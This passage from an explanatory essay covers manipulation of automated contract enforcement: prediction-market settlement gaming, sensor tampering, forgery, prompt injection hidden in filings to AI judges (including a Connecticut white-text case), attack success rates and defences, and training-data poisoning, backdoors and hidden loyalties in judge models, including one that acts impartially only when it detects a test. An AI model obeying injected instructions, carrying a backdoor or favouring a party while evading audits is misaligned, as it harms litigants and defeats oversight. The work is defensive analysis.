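Sources can also move together because a market connects them. Since February 12, 2026, Polymarket has offered a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin's price at the end of a five-minute period is at least as high as at the start, and nothing otherwise. The oracle, Chainlink, combines prices from many exchanges and takes medians at two stages. A large enough purchase on just one exchange can still shift the combined price, because traders who profit from price differences quickly bring the exchanges back into line.

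In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026), Dai, Jia and Yu of Stanford and Singapore Management University tested whether people were doing this. They matched more than 60 million Polymarket trade records with trades on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. They then compared Binance trading in the last ten seconds of each five-minute period before and after the contract launched.

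Once the contract was live, the imbalance between buying and selling in those ten seconds rose by about 50% relative to the rest of the period. The increase was about 3.9 times as large when Polymarket traders still considered the result close to even, which is when a small price change is most likely to change the result. In those close periods, about a quarter of the final price movement reversed within the next ten seconds, whereas a movement caused by real news would be expected to last.

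The researchers then looked at the 10% of periods with the largest final burst of trading relative to that period's normal trading. When Polymarket traders gave one outcome at least a 90% chance and the burst went against it, the favourite lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal periods. These bursts tended to come at night and at weekends, when it takes less money to move the price.

They labelled 821 of about 243,000 accounts as manipulators because these accounts had repeatedly profited in periods with large bursts. Over two months, the 821 accounts made $8.2 million in those periods and roughly broke even in the others. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million.

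The profit figures are the weaker part of the evidence because the accounts were selected for having made money, and Dai and colleagues acknowledge that some may have been lucky. A large late trade would also change outcomes whatever its motive. For example, a dealer who has sold the contract might buy Bitcoin only to hedge against possible losses. The researchers answer that a dealer has almost nothing to hedge once the contract is nearly decided, and would buy gradually as the exposure grew, while these trades came in one burst at the end.

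A rule change on August 14, 2026 provided better evidence. Polymarket began settling the contract on the average price over the last 60 seconds, so a push in the last ten seconds now moves the settlement price by only a sixth as much. The pattern largely disappeared, although people trading on news or hedging would have had little reason to stop. In the 79 days before the change, bursts against a near-certain favourite succeeded 27% of the time, compared with 0.7% in normal periods. Afterwards they succeeded 2.5% of the time, compared with 2.0% in normal periods.

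Over the same 79 days, 921 accounts that the researchers classified as manipulators made $7.4 million in the periods with large bursts. In an equally long stretch after the change, they made $8,000. Some of the drop would have happened anyway, because accounts selected for past profits tend to do worse later and only 323 of them kept trading. But the drop is very large, and the success rates, which don't depend on how accounts were classified, also fell. The researchers found little sign that manipulators had adapted by spreading their trades over the full minute.

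A longer contract also seems to help. The fifteen-minute version used the same oracle and attracted more trading than any other contract of its type until the five-minute one arrived. Its final burst was only about 7% above normal, with no detectable reversal. Dai and colleagues also suggest choosing the closing moment at random, limiting how many contracts one person can hold, or taxing trades made just before settlement. A limit on holdings reduces the attacker's gain, but the operator must be able to tell when two accounts belong to the same person.

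### Measuring for longer

Similarly, a ten-minute spike of 5°C in a thermometer reading raises the hourly mean by 5 × 10/60, or about 0.8°C. If the spike comes when the temperature is already at its highest, it raises the daily maximum by the full 5°C, because the maximum depends on a single instant.

On April 15 the temperature before the spike was 16.9°C. If Polymarket had settled the contract on the warmest hour's average, ten minutes of extra heat would have raised that evening hour's average to about 17.7°C, probably less than the warmest hour of the afternoon. To lift the average above the afternoon's peak of 18.8°C, an attacker would have had to keep the sensor 5°C too warm for about 23 minutes, which is possible but means spending more than twice as long beside an instrument at an airport.

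Taking the median of the hour's readings would protect even better against a short attack, because a spike lasting less than half the hour cannot push the median outside the range of the genuine readings. But both methods change what the contract covers. A farmer insured against frost may lose a crop in half an hour, and an hourly average could hide the frost. When the contract needs to cover brief extremes, the designer has to keep the short window and rely more on the other checks.

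### Waiting for the final figure and comparing it with its neighbours

ISW now posts a note on its map while staff are making changes and another when the day's version is final. The Myrnohrad edit would not have affected a contract settled using only the final version, because ISW removed the edit before the next day's work and never included it in an authorised assessment.

Waiting a day or two does little harm in most commercial disputes, but the delay is useful only if somebody examines the data during it and can catch errors such as a false temperature reading.

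The obvious way to check a thermometer is to compare it with nearby stations. Some stations are always a degree warmer than others, so the comparison should use changes in temperature instead of levels. If one station warms by 5°C in 12 minutes while its neighbours stay steady or cool slightly, either the weather was very local or something happened to the sensor. Other instruments at the same site, such as a humidity sensor, can help show whether the air really warmed. Heating air from 16.9°C to 21.9°C without changing its moisture would cut a relative humidity of 60% to about 44%, so if the site reports the extra warmth but unchanged relative humidity, a sensor is probably faulty. The plunge in relative humidity on April 15 is consistent with real heating of the air around the sensor, but it doesn't show where the heat came from.

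The alarm level needs care because normal weather can cause false alarms. If it trips the alarm on one reading in 1,000, a station that reports every ten minutes will produce about one false alarm a week. Checking only the day's highest reading, which decides the contract, would reduce this to perhaps one every few years if that reading were typical. The true rate will be higher, because a day's highest reading is more likely than most to be unusual.

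An alarm should suspend payment but not automatically discard the reading. Otherwise, a party that would lose money from a genuine heatwave could tamper with neighbouring stations to get the correct figure thrown out. The rules should specify in advance whether a meteorologist or a vote will decide such cases, though voting has its own weaknesses.

Hallali noticed the anomaly quickly because his company certified insurance policies for clients at the airport and he was already watching the station. An enforcement system can let people like him spot problems by publishing its evidence before it pays out and allowing anyone to object within a fixed time. A small deposit, refunded if the objection has merit, would discourage people from objecting just to cause delay.

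### Meeting the measure and defeating its purpose

In the Bitcoin case, the oracle's price was accurate. People really had bought Bitcoin at that price, though some seem to have done so only to win a bet. *Prediction market platforms*, by the French regulator ANJ, warns more generally that bettors who can influence an event have a financial incentive to do so, for example by sabotaging a sports performance. Checking the data will not detect this kind of manipulation, because the data are accurate.

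Parties to an agreement can similarly produce misleading evidence, even when the instruments work correctly, by behaving well only while somebody is measuring. Volkswagen is the best-known example. American regulators tested new cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that recognised the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and switched the emission controls fully on. On the road, the software reduced the emission controls, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

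Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by putting portable equipment in cars and driving them on ordinary roads. The US Environmental Protection Agency publicly accused Volkswagen in September 2015, and the company admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The European Union has since added road tests, which are harder for a car's software to detect.

The general defense is to measure at times and in ways that the monitored party cannot predict. Suppose a fishing company exceeds its daily limit on 20 days of a 100-day season. An inspector who announces ten visits in advance will probably find nothing. Ten unannounced visits on randomly chosen days have about a 90% chance of including at least one of those 20 days.

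Parties reasonably want to know what they are agreeing to, which limits how much the designer can keep secret. The contract can list every permitted test and the method of choosing among them, and keep only the choice secret. The inspector can draw the test dates by lot before the season and leave a sealed copy with a third party, to show that nobody picked them to suit one side.

Unannounced visits don't help if the measure itself is poor. A software supplier that has promised to answer every support request within four hours can meet that target by sending automatic acknowledgements. The parties can fix this by adding a second measure that is hard to satisfy in the same way, such as the share of customers who have to ask again. When the supplier learns to game that too, for instance by making it tedious to reopen a request, the parties will have to revise the contract.

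### Forged documents and photographs

Sensors tend to belong to someone other than the parties, but in an automated insurance or refund system, the claimant usually supplies the evidence. A claimant can reuse an old photograph of a damaged car, alter the total on a repair invoice, or use an AI model to generate a fake photograph or invoice. Image generators have made forgery much easier because a forger no longer needs a damaged car or any skill at editing pictures.

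Software that looks for signs of forgery is useful for deciding which claims to examine, but if it could reject claims by itself, it would probably reject many honest ones. Suppose 200 of 10,000 claims contain forged evidence, and the software catches 90% of the forgeries but also flags 5% of the honest claims. It flags 180 forgeries and 490 honest claims, so almost three-quarters of the flagged claims are honest. Its accuracy will also fall if forgers can test their images against it before submitting them.

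Getting the important facts from someone other than the claimant is safer. A clerk can ask the garage for its own copy of the invoice, using contact details that don't come from the document, and compare it with the payment. At $20 a check, checking the 670 flagged claims costs $13,400, while checking all 10,000 would cost $200,000. Checking only the flagged claims misses 20 forgeries, which may be acceptable for claims of a few hundred dollars but not for claims of $50,000. A garage that shares in the proceeds will confirm a false invoice, so large claims may need an inspector who sees the car.

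### What a signature proves

A digital signature lets the recipient check where a file came from and whether anyone has altered it since it was signed. The sender's software computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file. This protects evidence on its way to the judge, because a signed landing record will fail the check if a forger changes even one figure.

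A valid signature doesn't prove that a figure is true. A thermometer that signs its readings will still produce a valid signature for 21.9°C while somebody heats it. If ISW had signed its maps, an employee with the right to publish could have signed the one showing the false advance. The Bitcoin prices would also have passed a signature check, since they were real prices. If somebody has stolen the key, a signature doesn't even prove who sent the file.

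Provenance records document a file's history. Under Content Credentials, an open standard for images and other media, a camera can sign a photograph at capture, and editing software can add a signed note of each change. These signatures can show that a picture came from a particular camera and that someone later cropped it. But the record can also be valid when a claimant has photographed a printed fake or a neighbour's damaged car. Many honest claimants will submit photographs without these records, because their phones don't create them or a messaging service removed them, so a missing record is poor evidence of fraud.

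Two other problems are easier to fix. Someone can submit an old signed reading as if it were new. The system can prevent this by requiring the signed part to include the date, device and case number. A party may also submit only its favourable readings. If the device numbers its readings in sequence, the judge can see that, say, numbers 41 to 47 are missing and ask for them.

Signatures are most useful for establishing responsibility. When a signed record turns out to be false, investigators know which device or account produced it and can look for whoever had access at the time. That raises the chance of catching an attacker, but it doesn't make the evidence safe for the judge model to read, because a correctly signed document may still contain hidden instructions to the model.

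## Protecting the AI judge from instructions hidden in submissions

If a judge model follows an instruction that a party placed in its submission, that party influences the verdict without offering evidence.

### Why a model can mistake evidence for an instruction

A language model receives its input as one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text. In an arbitration system, the sequence might start with the operator's instructions, continue with the contract, and end with each party's submissions. Markers separate these parts, but the model processes them all in the same way, and nothing in its architecture distinguishes commands from data.

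Databases once had a similar weakness. An attacker could type a command into a web form that asked for a name, and the database would run it. Programmers largely fixed this by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never executes what somebody typed into a field. Language models have no equivalent separation. Developers train them to give the operator's instructions priority, which works most of the time but doesn't guarantee that a model will ignore instructions hidden in a submission.

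A judge model can't ignore everything phrased as an order either, because the evidence in a dispute often includes orders. A buyer's email with the line "ship the goods by Friday" may decide the case. The model has to weigh that line as evidence of what the buyer wrote, without following it as an instruction.

### A hidden message in a Connecticut court filing

In July 2026 Matthew Elliott, who was suing the New York Bariatric Group without a lawyer, filed documents in Connecticut Superior Court that contained instructions in white three-point type. The instructions told any AI model reading the filing to side with Elliott (Koebler, 2026, *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing Telling AI to Side With Them*). The court found that the text also directed the model to treat an earlier ruling by the clerk as an error (quoted in Berman, 2026, *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection*).

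Two of Elliott's filings had more blank space than the others, which revealed the hidden text. Judge Walter Spader Jr. noticed the extra space while reading on paper, according to *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026).

Elliott told the court that the instructions were an audit to find out whether it was using AI to read pleadings. But Elliott kept hiding messages after the court warned against it, including one on the morning of the hearing, and said these later ones were a joke. In an email to Koebler, Elliott argued that the instruction could only have gone unread or confirmed that the court used AI. Elliott overlooked the most important case, in which a model follows the instruction and nobody notices.

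On August 6 Spader withdrew Elliott's permission to file electronically. Elliott must now file every document on paper at the clerk's office, which the judge called the narrowest measure that would reliably address the conduct, according to QLS Proctor (2026). Elliott can continue the lawsuit and can still use AI to draft filings, but must check its output.

The hidden text affected no ruling, because the court does not use AI to review filings. Spader did use AI to prepare the decision, with Google's Gemini translating a Brazilian ruling on prompt injection and a Westlaw tool checking his authorities. Opposing lawyers may run filings through AI tools, and Spader held that the attempt to mislead any reader's tool was itself wrong. LawFuel's *Is This Hidden AI Prompt a New Problem for Lawyers?* (2026) advises law firms to treat every outside document as untrusted.

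Connecticut had recently adopted a court rule on AI, but the rule dealt with unreliable output and didn't mention manipulated input. Spader therefore relied on the court's inherent authority and the general duties of good faith and candour. An arbitrator's powers come mostly from the parties' agreement, so the agreement should explicitly forbid concealed text and specify the penalty.

The paper requirement is also a technical defence. White type leaves no ink on the page, so if somebody scans Elliott's next filing, any message hidden in white type will be gone before software reads it.

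### Experiments on AI judges

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 of the 863 publications screened on AI models that evaluate text. Five of the experiments it describes directly concern hidden instructions and similar tricks. Maloyan and Namiot ran one, and teams led by Raina, Shi, Li and Zhao ran the others. The AI judges in these experiments mostly scored or compared answers to questions, not legal claims.

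| Experiment | Attack | Judge models | Attackers' success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raina and colleagues (2024) | A phrase of a few words added to a text | Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 | Up to about 70% |
| Shi and colleagues (2024) | Wording found by automatic search, placed in one of several competing answers | Four open models, two benchmarks | 89–99% on average |
| Maloyan and Namiot (2025) | Four kinds of injection, on four tasks | Three open models, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus | 50–68% on open models, 27–44% on the other two |
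| Li and colleagues (2025) | 15 methods, against seven defences | 12 models | 100% on three small open models, about 70% on GPT-4o |
| Zhao and colleagues (2025) | Almost empty answers that look like the start of a solution | GPT-4o, o1, Claude 4 and open models | Up to 80–90% wrongly accepted |

These success rates are out of date. Developers have since replaced the commercial models in the table, several of them more than once, and the open models were small even by the standards of the time. The patterns in the results will probably hold for longer than the exact rates.

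In a study by Shi and colleagues, the attacker controlled one answer and had never seen the competing ones. A program tried many wordings on an open model and kept those that shifted the verdict. This worked far better than the best handwritten attack, which succeeded about 40% of the time. Wording found on Llama 3 8B also succeeded 88% of the time against Claude 3 Sonnet and 79% against GPT-4, so keeping the judge model's name secret gives an operator little protection.

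How easily an AI judge can be fooled also depends on the task. Raina and colleagues found it easier to inflate a score given to a single text than to win a comparison between two. Li and colleagues found that judges of translations were much easier to fool than judges of mathematical reasoning. By analogy, a dispute over whether a payment arrived on time should be safer than one over whether a report was of "professional quality", though none of these experiments tested contracts.

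Two results give reason to doubt that a better model will solve the problem. Zhao and colleagues found that their judges made mistakes because they tried to solve the question themselves instead of reading the submitted answer, and larger models did this more. Once this flaw was known, extra training on the kind of answers that had caused the mistakes cut the error to almost zero. Li and colleagues got past the defences of a commercial judging service run by Alibaba. Ordinary attacks failed, but an automatically refined attack followed by a long stretch of irrelevant text raised average scores from about 1.5 to more than 6.

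### Attacks on the judge's own instructions

Al Masoud and colleagues write a verdict as *R* = *P*(*X*, *C*), where the model *P* produces the result *R* from the submitted material *X* and the context *C*, which includes the operator's instructions and the criteria for deciding. A party to a dispute normally controls only part of *X*. Someone who can change *C* is in a stronger position, because the model has learned to follow instructions in *C*.

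Maloyan and Namiot found that, averaged over their tests, attacks on the system's own instructions succeeded about 15 percentage points more often than attacks through submitted content.

An attack on an AI judge's instructions can be hard to recognize. In a 2026 experiment reviewed by Al Masoud and colleagues, Ding and colleagues made small changes to a judge's written criteria and kept the versions that still did well on a standard benchmark. On other material, the altered criteria cut the judge's accuracy by up to 9.5% for helpfulness and 27.9% for harmlessness. Independent evaluators rated the altered criteria as better written than the originals, so a careful read-through would probably not have caught them. Operators can protect against this by controlling who may edit the instructions.

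Parties can still influence *C* if the system is badly designed. For example, the system might summarise the first round of submissions and paste the summary into the instructions for the second round. The AI judge may then treat a sentence written by one party as if it came from the operator. The summary should stay with the rest of the untrusted material.

### What developers report for current models

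Developers now publish prompt injection results for new models, mostly from tests of agents, which are models that operate software for a user. In a direct attack, the user tries to override the operator's instructions. In an indirect attack, the instructions arrive in material such as an email or an uploaded file, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* explains. A submission that contains hidden instructions for an AI judge is an indirect attack.

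OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks in the company's own tests, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI generated the attacks with an automated attacker that it also uses in training, so the model had already been trained against similar attacks. The security firm Gray Swan provided an outside test with 1,810 attacks collected from its competitions. Given 15 attempts per scenario, attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

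Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5, released in July, are lower still. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios and a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts in a Gray Swan test. The two companies' Gray Swan results may not come from the same set of attacks, so they don't show which model is safer. The numbers will also soon be out of date, because Anthropic had already released a newer flagship by November 9, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

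Results for slightly older models show how much persistence helps an attacker. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat.

| Model | Setting | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Strong attacks selected by Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 |
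| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | Not given | 57.1% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, no safeguards | 0% | 0% within 200 |

If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 99% of the time, not 63%. Evidently some situations resist whatever the attacker tries, while others let an attack through quickly. The zero in the last row shows that the same model can be safe in one setting and weak in another, so operators have to test their own systems rather than rely on the model's general reputation.

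A party can't file 100 versions of the same invoice, but it may be able to rehearse on a simulator or a similar model.

The low figures may understate the risk, for two reasons. First, most of these tests ask whether an injected instruction can make an agent do something plainly harmful, such as stealing data or making an unauthorised payment. When an arbitrator's model wrongly finds for the supplier, its output looks normal, which makes the problem harder for safeguards to recognise, so attacks on verdicts could succeed more often. Second, attackers keep inventing new methods. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark built around long business tasks by the security vendor PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. According to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

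### Persuasion without instructions

A party can also influence a verdict with text that contains no instructions. In the doctoral thesis *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) separates attacks that insert a command from attacks that shift the verdict through the content itself. The second kind overlaps with ordinary advocacy, which the system has to allow.

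Researchers measure persuasion by changing one feature of a submission while leaving its substance alone, then checking whether the verdict changes. Ye and colleagues built such a test for twelve biases, including preferences for answers that are longer, appear in a particular position, cite an authority, or supposedly have majority support. Al Masoud and colleagues report that the models favoured longer answers and certain positions in some settings, but give no separate results for false authority or tone.

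When Zheng and colleagues popularised AI judges in 2023, they had GPT-4 compare pairs of deliberately similar answers to 80 questions. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in only 65% of pairs after they swapped the order of the answers. They also padded 23 answers by repeating points in different words. GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4.

Bias in AI judges persists. In 2026, Lai and colleagues used one model to search for unknown biases in others and built a benchmark from the results. Even strong judges made errors on more than half of it. The error rate would be much lower on ordinary cases, since the benchmark cases were chosen to cause trouble, but a party that wants to mislead the judge will also look for such cases.

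Human judges aren't always consistent either. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) asked German legal professionals to roll dice, loaded to total either 3 or 9, before sentencing a hypothetical shoplifter. Those who rolled 9 proposed about eight months on average, compared with about five for those who rolled 3. The experiment tested the effect of irrelevant numbers, so it doesn't show whether people resist long or confident arguments better than models do. To find out, researchers would have to give human arbitrators and models the same files with the same changes.

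An operator can run a judge model on a case in both orders and compare the results, whereas a human arbitrator who has read the case in one order can't read it afresh in the other. But a style of argument that sways the model will work in every case it decides, while human arbitrators may differ in what persuades them. If experienced claimants discover that ten-page statements do better than two-page ones, everyone who hears about it will soon file ten pages, and those who don't will lose cases they should have won. A page limit for both sides is a simple remedy.

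### Defences and how each one fails

The most direct defence is to show the model only what a human reader would see. The system turns each page into an image, reads the text back from the image and passes on only that text, which removes white type, hidden layers and metadata. The system can also compare the recovered text with the text stored in the original file. If page 9 shows 300 words but the file contains 340 for that page, a clerk should look at it. The law firm Holland & Hart, in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, recommends that litigators check both filings and discovery material for invisible text.

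This would have caught Elliott's instructions, but it would not catch an instruction in ordinary type on page 212 of an exhibit, that people could see but nobody will read. Software may also be able to read very pale grey type that most people can't see, so the system should discard or flag faint text.

Instructions in plain view are easier to stop if the judge never reads the documents. One model extracts facts into a form with fixed fields, such as the delivery date, the amount paid and who signed. A separate judge model receives only the form, so a sentence in a document can't reach it through a field that accepts only a date.

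However, the extracting model still reads the hostile text and may follow its instructions to enter a false date. Each entry should therefore include the page number and the words that support it, so that a simple program can check that the date appears there. The form also leaves out any information it has no field for. This is acceptable in a dispute over late deliveries, but not in one over whether an architect's design was negligent, where the evidence consists of reasoning. If the form's designer adds a free-text field for that reasoning, instructions can pass through it to the judge.

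The AI judge should only be able to return a verdict from a fixed list, with reasons. It doesn't need access to payments, email or other parties' files. It also shouldn't choose its own human reviewer, although the American Arbitration Association's AI does. It would be safer to have software that never reads submissions pick the reviewer at random. These limits stop a hijacked judge from emptying an account or picking a lenient reviewer, but they can't stop it from giving the wrong verdict in the case at hand, which is usually all the attacker wants.

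Running each case twice, with the parties' submissions in opposite order, reveals verdicts that depend on position. If the two verdicts differ, a person decides. This doubles the cost of the model, but that cost will usually be small compared with a $20,000 claim. The check doesn't detect an argument or instruction that works equally well in both positions, and Shi and colleagues designed their search to find such wording.

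A system can also scan submissions for suspicious text and send what it finds to a person. Some scanners measure how improbable a sequence of words is, because attacks found by automatic search are often gibberish. Others use a second model to check whether the text contains instructions. Scanners raise false alarms, for example in a dispute about a computer manual, because the manual itself consists mostly of instructions. Li and colleagues found that model-based detectors were among the most effective defences they tried, but were expensive to run. The other leading method, which scrambles how the text is split into tokens, made the judge worse at deciding honest cases.

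Another reason for a person to review a flagged document is that the party who filed it may not have written the hidden instruction. A dishonest supplier could hide an instruction in an invoice, wait for its customer to file the invoice as evidence, and then accuse the customer of cheating. The system should establish who created the text before anyone loses the case because of it.

Penalties are most useful when the other defences already work well. Adding a hidden sentence takes almost no effort, so even a small chance of success may justify the attempt. OpenAI's internal figure implies a success rate of 0.21%. At that rate, an instruction that would turn a lost $20,000 case into a win is worth $42 on average. If the system catches one attempt in ten and the penalty is $5,000, the attempt costs $500 on average, which is more than it is worth. At a success rate of 20%, the same instruction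 would be worth $4,000, and the penalty would be too small to deter anyone.

Elliott's case shows the limits of deterrence, since a court order and an approaching hearing didn't stop the hidden messages.

### What happens when the attacker knows the defence

An attacker who knows the defence and adapts to it does considerably better than one who reuses existing attacks. Shi and colleagues searched partly for wording that sounded natural, which made scanners that look for gibberish less effective. The three detection methods they tested missed 40–100% of the attacks. In Maloyan and Namiot's experiments, attackers evaded individual defences 32–67% of the time.

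Maloyan's thesis reports that layering protective instructions, conventional filters and a second model that screens text cut the attack success rate from 90% to 15–25%. Having several different models vote also reduced it. If these rates apply to current models, even 15% is far too high for a system that pays out money automatically.

The older experiments probably overstate the danger now. According to VentureBeat, Gray Swan's adaptive attack tool succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 in 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, and safeguards reduced this to 2.09%. The model did worse in a browser. These results are much better than those of the older experiments, which tested a different task, but even with safeguards an adaptive attacker would succeed in about one of every 50 attempts.

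Changing the wording of the prompt alone can also make a judge much more robust. Li and colleagues found that the choice of prompt template, the standard text that surrounds the submissions and tells the judge what to do, could change a judge's robustness by up to 40 percentage points. An operator can test a dozen templates against known attacks with very little effort.

### One dispute from filing to verdict

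Suppose a bakery buys an oven for $20,000. The contract entitles it to a refund if the oven can't hold 230°C for an hour with a full load. The bakery loads the oven fully, measures only 205°C, and claims its money back.

The supplier files a 12-page report in which a certified engineer truthfully states that the oven held 230°C for an hour. The report doesn't mention that the engineer tested the oven empty. On page 9, the supplier has also added a 40-word instruction in white type telling any AI reader to reject the claim.

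The system converts the report into images and finds that the file's text for page 9 includes 40 words that aren't visible in the image. It withholds this hidden instruction from the AI judge, and a clerk asks the supplier to explain it. The engineer's statement passes because it is visible and true.

If the supplier had printed the instruction in normal type in an appendix, the image check would not have caught it. The extracting model would have read it and, in most cases, left it out, because the form has no field for it. If the model had instead followed the instruction and changed the bakery's measurement from 205°C to 235°C, the program that compares each entry with its source would not have found 235°C on the page.

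The judge model now receives a form with two tests. The bakery's own test shows 205°C, and a later one from a certified engineer shows 230°C. The model gives more weight to the engineer's test and rejects the claim, even when the system swaps the order of the parties. The scanner flags nothing, because an honest supplier would also file an engineer's report with a favourable result. A human arbitrator in a hurry might well make the same mistake.

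The form is at fault here because its designer based it on what test reports usually contain. If the designer had based it on the contract, it would have separate fields for temperature, duration and load. The supplier's entry for load would be blank, and the system could send the engineer a question about it before the judge saw the case. The bakery, which knows how the oven behaves when full, could also raise the point, as long as it receives the report and has time to reply.

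## Protecting the judge's training from planted data

The supplier in the oven dispute had to mislead the judge in one case. Someone who plants material in the judge model's training data can influence disputes that haven't started yet, and the submissions in those disputes may contain nothing suspicious.

### How a judge model is made

A developer first trains a general model on a huge collection of text, mostly from the public web. It then trains the model on example answers and on people's ratings of its answers, so that it follows instructions. An arbitration provider can train this model further on past decisions, as the American Arbitration Association did with more than 1,500 of its construction awards. Both the developer and the provider will later update their models. While deciding a case, the judge may also look up documents, such as earlier awards or technical standards, which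 can change its verdict without changing the model.

| Stage | Material | Who could plant something |
|---|---|---|
| General training | Web pages, books, computer code | Anyone who can publish on the web |
| Instruction training | Example answers and ratings | The developer's staff and contractors |
| Specialised training | Past awards, expert labels | Parties to earlier cases, labellers, the provider's staff |
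| Updates | New awards, corrections, user feedback | Any of these people, and current users |
| Retrieval during a case | Earlier awards, standards, web pages | Anyone who can add to the collection |

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often text that outsiders post in comment sections would reach a training set. The researchers found comment sections on 3.4% of about 182,000 sampled web pages, simulated adding text to them, and ran the pages through the filters used for an open model. About 0.13% of attempts would have succeeded. To get 250 documents into the training data at that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated commenting.

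An attacker needs far fewer attempts to influence a judge through the documents it retrieves than through its training data. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an experiment in which five planted documents per question steered a retrieval system more than 90% of the time. But the operator can delete planted documents without retraining anything, and can limit the judge to a collection that outsiders can't edit.

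User feedback is an easily overlooked way to plant training data. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity*, a report on defending AI systems against tampering, that users could shift a model's behaviour by giving a "thumbs up" to bad answers. A company with hundreds of disputes a year could do this to a judge by praising every summary that suits it. The provider therefore shouldn't train on the parties' ratings unless someone neutral has checked them.

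How far an attacker can raise its score depends heavily on its access to the judge's training data. In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in small judge models that scored answers from 1 to 5. An attacker who could only contribute texts, without choosing their scores, raised its own score by about 20%. An attacker who controlled the whole training set raised its score from 1.5 to 4.9.

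### A judge that favours one company

Suppose somebody wants a judge model to favour Northgate, an invented building company. The simplest result would be a model that gives Northgate's evidence slightly too much weight in every case. An auditor who compares enough verdicts will find this bias because it is always present.

A judge with a backdoor treats Northgate like anyone else until a trigger appears, such as a project code that the company includes only in filings it badly wants to win. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a simple model with a backdoor that names capital cities correctly even if the user suggests a wrong answer, but agrees with the user when a certain short phrase comes before the question. Without the phrase, its accuracy is about 88%, the same as before the backdoor was added. An auditor who doesn't know Northgate's code could similarly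 read thousands of sound verdicts without detecting the backdoor.

In the most sophisticated form of hidden loyalty, the model detects when Northgate's interests are at stake and works out how to help, with no fixed trigger or response. It might discount a witness in one case, read a deadline generously in another, and rule impartially if a case looks like a test. Each decision would have a plausible explanation, so even an auditor who suspected the right cases might not be able to prove that the model was favouring Northgate.

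Banerjee and Aarne rank the three in this order of difficulty. They thought the models of the time were incapable of the most sophisticated loyalties but expected that to change soon. Simpler versions already exist in the laboratory, and Lamerton and Roger (2026) found in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that questioning a model from outside can miss a narrow hidden loyalty.

Favouritism can also arise by accident. In July 2025, users found that xAI's model Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some political questions. The company called this unintended, according to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, which reserves the term "secret loyalty" for deliberate cases. A company that loses to Northgate is harmed as much by an accidental preference as by a planted one, so an auditor should look for both.

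### The 250-document experiment

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio, and they also trained versions of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into each training set at random positions. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

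The model was meant to produce gibberish when a trigger phrase appeared and write normally otherwise. An attack counted as successful if the perplexity of the model's output, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, was more than 50 higher with the trigger than without it.

The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. Training on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model did not protect the largest.

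Earlier work had assumed that an attacker controlled 0.1% of the training data. For the largest model, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length, and the number would rise with the size of the training set. If 250 documents are enough whatever the size, an attacker doesn't need to plant more as training sets grow, and has more places to hide them.

The team found the same pattern in smaller experiments. In one, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B (trained the finished model further) to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack's success rate. In another, they planted data that made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened this behavior.

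None of this shows that 250 documents could make a judge lean towards Northgate. A rare trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the training data, so nothing contradicts the planted documents. But Northgate's name would also appear in news stories, reviews and court reports, which might outweigh 250 flattering pages. Producing gibberish is all-or-nothing, whereas a biased judge has to write a normal award and change only who wins.

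The experiment also ended before the instruction training that every commercial model goes through, and even the 13-billion-parameter model was small. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise concludes that the result makes poisoning more plausible but doesn't prove that 250 documents could install a complex behaviour in a leading model.

### What later experiments add

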